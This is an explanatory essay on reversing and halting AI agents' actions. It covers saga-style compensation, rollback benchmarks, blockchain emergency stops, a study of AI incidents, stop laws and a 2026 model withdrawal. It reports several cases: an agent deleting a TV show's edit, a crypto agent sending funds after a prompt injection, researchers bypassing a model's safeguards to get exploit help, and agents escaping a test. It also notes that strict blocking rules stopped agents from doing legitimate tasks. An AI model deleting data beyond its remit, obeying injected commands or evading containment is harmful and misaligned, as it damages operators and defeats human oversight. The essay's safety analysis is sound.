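- Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. It reportedly wiped a finished season, and the show could not air, which suggests that nobody had a usable copy.

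These are news reports about single cases, so they don't show how often agents delete data. In a case as fast as the first one, only a limit on the agent's permissions or a good backup would have helped. Even a good backup lacks any data added after it was made. If a company backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the company loses 15 hours of work. The agent's credentials should not give access to the backups, because one mistake could then delete both the database and its backups.

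### A supplier payment as a saga

When no single system can restore everything, programmers often use a saga. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the method in 1987 for long database transactions. A developer divides a job into steps and gives each one a compensating action that cancels it. If the fourth step fails, the program cancels the third, then the second, then the first. Other people can see and act on each step before the program cancels it. A revert on Ethereum avoids this problem because no other transaction can run in the middle of the one being reverted.

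*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. It calls an action, such as reading a file, "idempotent" if it changes nothing, though programmers normally use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or many times. A reversible action can be undone exactly. A compensable action cannot be, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no compensation, or none that is practical.

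Suppose an agent receives a forged email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and then pays the supplier's invoice of €12,300:

| Step | Class | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice and the email | Changes nothing | No need | Nothing |
| 2. Replace the supplier's account number | Reversible, if the company saved the old number | Put the old number back | Nothing |
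| 3. Record the invoice as paid | Compensable | Add an entry that cancels the first | Both entries |
| 4. Send €12,300 through the bank | Depends on the time and the recipient | Cancel the payment or ask for the money back | Possibly the whole loss |
| 5. Email the supplier that the money is on its way | Compensable at best | Send a correction | The supplier has read the first email |

The payment's class changes during the day. If the bank holds payments until 6 p.m. and lets customers cancel them, the payment is reversible at 5 p.m. At 7 p.m. the company has to ask for the money back, so the payment is compensable if the recipient still has it. Once the thief has withdrawn the money and disappeared, the payment is practically irreversible. A developer therefore can't assign the "send payment" tool to one class and rely on that for every payment.

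A saga usually undoes steps in reverse order, which is also wrong for this emergency because it would correct the email before cancelling the payment. At 5:58 p.m., the company should cancel the payment first and correct the email afterwards. Reverse order works well when later steps depend on earlier ones, but meeting a deadline can matter more than keeping that order.

Researchers disagree even about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders in their least recoverable class, even if the sender can delete it. The first classification seems right for an email that gives a wrong delivery date, and the second for one that leaks a password.

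Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back an agent should go when its user changes the request. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, then undoes that step and everything after it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again, and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the agent does not check whether reversible steps conflict with the new request. In the supplier example, it would go back to step 3 and leave the forged account number from step 2 in the records. The agent might notice the number when it replans the rest of the job. If it did not, the next payment would also go to the thief.

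Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model cannot remove these costs, because they come from what the agent has already done. The remedy is to change the tools or the order of the steps. The company could hold the payment overnight and check any new account number by phone before releasing it. The payment would stay reversible for longer, but honest suppliers would be paid a day later.

### Tests of agent rollback

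An agent cannot undo an action properly if it does not know whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Without faults, the agents completed 83.54 per cent of the tasks. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.72 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53.33 per cent of all trials. For wire transfers, they did so in 35 per cent of trials, which would have paid the supplier twice.

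The main tests used two small open models, but the gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults also appeared with newer commercial ones. The most effective remedy, which did not depend on the model, was to have a program attach a unique label to each request. A service that has already handled that label returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Labels eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported them, but made no difference in the six of 12 tasks that used services with no protection against duplicates.

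Each Ethereum account numbers its transactions, and the network accepts each number only once, so resending the same signed payment does not pay twice. An agent can still duplicate a payment by signing a new one with the next number.

#### Compensating after a failure

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), moves the work of undoing actions out of the agent. RAC records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse and runs a compensating action for each completed call, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can supply these pairs, or RAC can use a language model to find them.

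The table compares RAC with a plain agent and with SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans a task and its compensations in advance. For customer-service tasks, it can count as success if the agent declines a request and leaves no side effects.

| Task | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail customer service | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom customer service | 45% | 100% | 99% |
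| Scheduling with temporary machine failures | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Scheduling with permanent machine failures | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three flight bookings, of which the third fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC and SagaLLM were about equally successful at customer service. RAC did better on the three harder tasks that Perera and colleagues added, but three runs per task is very little evidence. The researchers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. The flight task is the most direct test of rollback, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. When the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed in all three runs.

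Undoing too much can also do harm. In one additional run without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The run was simulated, so it wasted only computing time, but a real airline would have received thousands of pointless requests.

RAC's riskiest design choice is to assume that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find an action that compensates for it. A tool that wires money abroad might have no matching tool to reverse the transfer, and RAC would then treat it like one that only reads a file. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification needs more work. A safer default would be to treat any such tool as irreversible until somebody has checked it.

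*STRATUS*, a 2025 system of several agents that repair cloud services, divides repairs into bounded transactions. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it saves a checkpoint for each transaction and keeps a stack of completed actions. An undo agent reverses those actions if a measure of the fault's severity indicates that the repair should not be kept. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier systems on two benchmarks. This is good evidence that agents repair more when they can safely try things, but it does not measure how often the undo worked. The undo covers only the cloud service's own state, so a customer who missed a payment during a failed repair would still have missed it.

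*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores both the environment and the agent's recent context to an earlier point but keeps a summary of what went wrong. Without the summary, an agent may repeat the mistake it has just undone. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. It requires that someone can save and restore the whole environment, which a developer can do with a test website but not with a bank.

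#### Checking before the action

Other systems check whether an action can be undone before they allow it. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) restricted agents that repair online services to seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic. Each kind has a rule for retrying, reversing or compensating for it, and irreversible actions need a person's authorisation. With these limits, the share of cases in which agents caused harm fell from 77 to 4 per cent in simulation and from 90 per cent to zero in live tests.

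The improvement probably comes more from the short list of actions than from the ability to reverse them. A reversible action can still do damage while it lasts. In traffic records from the technology company Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177.

POLAR looks for a way to reverse each proposed action and blocks the action if it can't find a good enough one. This raised agents' average scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, but it often lowered scores on retail tasks and for stronger models. One model's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues note that these scores don't measure how much harm the system prevented. Still, the results suggest that a strict rule against irreversible actions can stop an agent from doing its job.

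Waghmare and Sufi list 536 tools that agents can use through a common standard, 203 of which can change something. They put 115 of the 203, or 57 per cent, in the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts and may overstate how recoverable the tools' effects are. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and moved 67 to a less recoverable class and six to a more recoverable one.

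Asking a person to approve such actions avoids blocking them outright but creates a lot of work. In recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, Waghmare and Sufi's most complete system would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times if approval were required for every change. Classifying actions by reversibility therefore did not reduce interruptions, although it helped catch more attacks.

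Nearly all these results come from simulations and benchmarks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found only one study with evidence from agent applications in real use. The evidence from smart contracts is stronger in this respect, because the recoveries involved real money and thieves who were trying to keep it.

### Bank reversals and final settlement

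Banks can often return a payment, but most bank reversals are compensating actions too. When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank refunds the customer and, if the dispute succeeds, recovers the money from the shop's bank. The original payment stays in the records.

Banks add rules about who has to pay, and institutions that can enforce them. The rules vary widely by type of payment. Consumers in the euro area can generally get an ordinary direct debit refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason. If somebody sends a bank transfer to the wrong account, the bank can ask for it back, but the recipient usually has to agree. A transfer through Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is final once it reaches the receiving bank's account. A company that wants to be able to reverse its agent's mistaken payments should therefore choose the payment method carefully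 rather than assume that a bank can fix them.

Agents that pay in cryptocurrency lack even these limited protections. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. The agent was ordinary software, so its operator could change its instructions, replace its model or delete it, but none of this would cancel a transfer already made on a blockchain.

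The same applies to theft. AIxbt, another agent with its own cryptocurrency, sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had injected a command. StakeWise could burn and replace its own tokens, but ether has no issuer who can do that. Recovering the stolen ether would take the thief's cooperation, an exchange willing to freeze the money when the thief tried to cash out, or another fork of Ethereum, which nobody would seriously consider for $100,000.

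Spending limits therefore matter more for these agents than for agents that pay through a bank. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip and forced AIxbt's attacker to make at least 100 transfers to take $100,000.

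## Who may order a stop, and when may the system restart?

In March 2024 the lending protocol Liqwid gave its core team a kill switch that needs only one signature and can halt the protocol's markets within 5 to 15 minutes if a price feed fails. Liqwid also kept a slower pause that needs four signatures. Designers of emergency controls must decide how much a control stops and who may use it, and Elem and Talmon classify controls by these two choices.

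### Scope and authority

Scope has five levels, from a whole blockchain down to a single account. Authority has three: a signer set, a delegated body or a governance vote. Together they make a grid of 15 cells, shown here with one case in each:

| Scope | Signer set | Delegated body | Governance vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: everything on one blockchain | BNB Chain's halt, 2022 | Poly Network's response to a $611 million theft, 2021 | Ethereum's fork after The DAO, 2016 |
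| Asset: one token, whoever holds it | Tether's freezes | The Gnosis bridge board's block on transfers, 2025 | Yearn's destruction of stolen tokens, 2025 |
| Protocol: one service | Balancer's automatic pause, 2025 | Aave's guardians | MakerDAO's shutdown mechanism, since abandoned |
| Module: one function of a service | Rari's pause on borrowing, 2022 | Aave's pause on a single reserve | MakerDAO's emergency limits on USDC, 2023 |
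| Account: particular addresses | Sonic's freeze, 2025 | StakeWise's recovery, 2025 | Sui's vote on the Cetus money, 2025 |

Two controls can affect the same things but differ in who may use them. The exchange Bybit listed the blockchain VeChain as having hidden powers to freeze funds. VeChain replied that a community vote had authorized its blocklist in December 2019, after a theft, and that no administrator could use it alone. They disagreed about who held the power, which matters to people deciding whether to keep money on VeChain.

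The authority categories are less clear than they appear in the table. In both the BNB Chain halt and the freeze of the Cetus thief's money on Sui, the operators who approve blocks acted together. But Elem and Talmon count the halt as the act of a signer set and the freeze as the act of a delegated body. There are so few delegated cases that classifying one differently could change how the two groups compare.

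Elem and Talmon advise letting a few people contain a theft quickly and saving votes for decisions such as what to do with frozen money. They favour delegated bodies with written limits. The emergency council of Curve, a token exchange, can stop the exchange from issuing new reward tokens but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. Elem and Talmon also want such councils to be reauthorised regularly, so that nobody keeps emergency powers by default.

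They have also proposed that, before the next incident, the Gnosis community publish its criteria for intervening, including how much of the chain's money an exploit must affect. This is sensible because after a theft, everyone knows who would gain from an exception.

### The cost formula

To compare designs, Elem and Talmon add up what each one is expected to cost:

expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption)

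Part of the total loss is users' trust, which is lost whether or not an incident occurs. The rest is a sum over every type of incident, which accounts for how likely the incident is, how fast it does damage, and how much stopping it disrupts other users.

Suppose a protocol has a 5 per cent chance each year of suffering one type of attack. The attack takes $1 million a minute, up to $100 million, and any stop causes $2 million of disruption. The protocol can give the power to order a stop to a signer set, a council or a vote. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each option, in millions of dollars, and how it changes under two other assumptions.

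| | Standing cost | Containment time | Expected cost | If the alert comes 30 minutes late | If the first transaction takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 3.0 | 30 minutes | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Council | 0.5 | 75 minutes | 4.35 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Vote | 0 | 3 days | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

For the signer set, the sum is 3 + 0.05 × (30 + 2) = 4.6. The $100 million cap is an addition to the formula. Without it, the calculated loss from a three-day vote would be $4.32 billion, more than the protocol ever held.

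The council is cheapest in the basic case, but only by $250,000. If the signer set's standing cost were $2.7 million instead of $3 million, the signer set would be cheapest. Nobody can measure a standing cost that precisely, and Elem and Talmon describe such quantities as aids to structured thinking.

The last two columns matter more. The formula measures containment time from the first alert, so it leaves out earlier losses. If the alert comes half an hour late, or the whole theft fits into one transaction, the vote is the cheapest control because it costs nothing to maintain. Having no emergency control would cost even less, $5 million a year, because a vote that comes too late adds disruption without containing anything. A vote can still be worth having because it may recover frozen money, which the formula does not count.

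The disruption figure is also hard to estimate. Elem and Talmon suggest multiplying the share of the system that stops by one minute's trading volume, then adjusting for how strongly the community objects to intervention. For a protocol that trades $144 million a day, one minute's volume is $100,000, which seems far too low for a stop that lasts a week.

### When several companies control the agent

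For a company that runs its own agents, the standing cost is close to zero no matter who holds the stop button. With the other figures unchanged, the expected cost is $1.6 million if an employee on duty can stop the agent, $3.85 million if a committee has to agree, and $5.1 million if the decision takes three days. The employee should therefore be able to act alone, provided that the button can only stop the agent, not change what it does.

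The scope half of the grid also applies fairly well to AI agents. A stop can cover every agent that uses a model, all of one company's agents, one tool or a single agent.

The rules about who may order a stop carry over less well to AI agents, because on a blockchain the people with that authority can usually carry out the stop themselves. When a contract's guardians sign the pause transaction, the code enforces the pause. An airline may have the right to stop its rebooking agent, but it still needs the hotel service to cancel a credential and the cloud company to shut down a server.

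Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in the latest Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They spread responsibility for managing agents' risks across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can make agents safe on its own.

Splitting control among several companies makes a complete stop less reliable. If a stop needs four companies to act, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all four do so is only about 66 per cent. A contract's council has to agree on one decision, but these companies also have to find one another, confirm that the request is genuine and decide who goes first.

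Perez gives an earlier example from computer security, the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names had to work together to contain it. The group relied on goodwill, since any member who disliked a request could leave. Stopping an agent that operates across several companies' systems would require the same kind of cooperation, probably in much less time.

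Perez would require these companies to agree on an interruption plan before an agent goes into service. The law would oblige each company to keep its part of the stop working, and public authorities could order the companies to stop the agent in an emergency. This seems the right way to adapt the contract model, because it separates the people who decide on a stop from those who carry it out, but settles in advance who must obey whom.

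### 1,213 incidents

Perez examined 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, no one stopped the system.

Most of the 241 stops came from institutions:

- Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases.
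- Government agencies ordered 58 stops.
- Courts ordered 41.
- Providers of underlying services cut the system off in 34.
- A technical control built into the system stopped it in 32.

Only the last group, about 13 per cent of the stops, fits the usual picture of a kill switch.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. Of the remaining 632, Perez attributes 506 to a lack of legal or institutional authority and 126 to a lack of technical means. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Researchers documented its errors and racial bias, but American courts kept using it because no institution was responsible for suspending it.

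The result is reversed for agents. Of the 35 cases in which a system that Perez classes as agentic lacked something, 30 lacked the technical means. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study offers very little evidence about agents that handle payments or company databases.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first classified the cases independently. They gave the same answer in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements with rules fixed in advance and some personal review. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the classification of five.

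The 80 per cent figure seems fairly robust to coding errors, since no stop occurred in 82.6 per cent of the 677 cases that both models coded identically. But the 80 per cent figure is a poor estimate for AI systems in general, because a stop that prevents harm rarely becomes a reported incident. Lists of blockchain exploits also rarely include successful stops.

The distinction between a stop and a later withdrawal also seems slight. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian as a stop, but not a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Many of the 241 stops may therefore have come too late to reduce the reported harm.

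The finding about missing authority is weaker because it depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule treated deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the share attributed to missing authority would fall from 80 per cent to 28 per cent. Reclassifying all of them would be extreme, but Perez acknowledges that some readers would classify many of these cases differently.

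### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system that is already running.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to shut down a system to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Many officials therefore have this power, but none is responsible for being ready to use it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension or recall.

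The leading AI companies' safety policies mostly concern models that are not yet in use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or halting development or deployment in certain circumstances. According to Perez, none of the three policies provides for halting a model that is already running.

#### The EU's two stop clauses

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a "safe state", a term the Act does not define. Under Article 26, a company using the system must suspend it if the company has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used correctly. Public authorities can restrict or recall systems, but they may not press the stop button themselves.

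The Act can also give the duty to the wrong company. If a software firm puts its own name on a high-risk system that another company built and still runs, the software firm becomes the provider. It then has to supply the stop button, although the original company may be the only one able to stop the model. The original company must cooperate, but Perez points out that this requirement is meant for proving compliance and does not mention an emergency stop.

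An agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category. The category includes safety components of electricity and water supplies, as well as some systems that decide on people's credit. An agent that controls a grid operator's batteries is therefore more likely to need a stop button than one that pays the operator's suppliers.

The Data Act's rule on stopping smart contracts, Article 36, began to apply in September 2025 but does not name who should order the stop. The article covers contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, not lending protocols or token exchanges in general. It also requires the vendor to make it possible to archive the transaction data and code when a contract ends.

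In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, whose main starting date was August 2026, by up to 16 months and deleting Article 36 of the Data Act. The dates and duties in the original texts are therefore an unreliable guide to what companies must do now.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

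The bill covers few companies but a wide range of incidents. It applies to a company only if the company offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Covered incidents include ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. They also include an AI system hiding an action from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, regardless of how much harm results.

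The covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down. This range is a strength of the bill because the Secretary could stop one customer's agent without stopping everyone's. However, the order goes to the company that offers the technology, so a bank that runs a faulty agent on a rented model would usually have no duties under the bill.

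The Secretary could act only after deciding that an incident had occurred, and companies would have 15 days to report one. That may be quick enough for an investigation, but it can't replace an operator's own stop. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which preceded it by only a few days. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

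A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which government inspectors would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

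These rules let the government order a stop quickly and let the company challenge it. But the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for ending it. A company could fix the fault and still not know what would persuade the Secretary to lift the order.

The Singapore Consensus has no legal force. Bengio and colleagues make interruptibility one of ten principles for managing agents, alongside human oversight, traceable identity and giving an agent no more access than it needs. Traceable identity and limited access also help with stopping, because a company can stop an agent more precisely if it knows which agent is acting and what it can reach.

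### The June 2026 withdrawal

The United States government has already caused a shutdown without a kill-switch law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A related model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

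Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

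The order applied to particular people, but Anthropic lacked the means to separate users by nationality, so the stop affected everyone, including American cyber-defenders. USDC's blocklist, by contrast, can block a single address. The case supports Elem and Talmon's warning that narrow stops need technical preparation.

The reasons for the order were also disputed. The government cited the method of getting around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding and never published the order. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

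The restart was more orderly than the stop. Anthropic trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the method, and the government validated the fix. Officials had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez believes current laws almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based return.

It still had a weakness, because showing that a classifier blocks one method doesn't show that it blocks others. OpenAI had the same problem in July, when its agents found another way out within a day of the tests resuming. A good restart test should repeat the original attempt and also try new ways to cause the same kind of failure.

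### Rules for restarting

No law in Perez's survey says who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate the conditions for restarting after the stop had begun. Perez proposes that a public emergency order should give its reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The order should also state the conditions for restarting and who may certify them, and the people it affects should get a prompt review.

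Automatic expiry suits an order that one party imposes on another. An authority that has stopped a model used by millions of people should have to keep justifying the stop. Ivanov and colleagues' safe pause gives smart-contract users similar protection.

A company's own agent should have the opposite default and stay off until somebody restarts it, as EU trading rules require after an algorithm has disabled itself. A timer could restart the agent before anyone has fixed the fault. Some researchers have proposed applying the same default to hardware, with computer chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. The chips' usefulness would depend on the judgement of whoever renews it.

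Restarting should usually take more agreement than stopping. One employee can stop a payment agent on suspicion, because a mistaken stop delays some payments, while a mistaken restart can send the money to a thief. The company could require a second person to approve the restart, ideally somebody not under pressure to clear the backlog.

The company also has to decide how long to investigate before restarting. Suppose each day without a purchasing agent costs €10,000 in extra staff time. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault remains and would cost another €300,000, restarting immediately has an expected cost of €30,000. A check that would settle whether the fault remains is worth up to three days' delay, and one that would only halve the risk is worth up to a day and a half.

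Staff should correct a payment agent's stored data, replace any credential an attacker may have copied and check its unpaid invoices against the bank's records before restarting it. The agent can then prepare payments for a person to send, and later send small ones itself. Staff should also write down, before the restart, what would make them stop the agent again, because after several days of paying invoices by hand they will want the restart to work.
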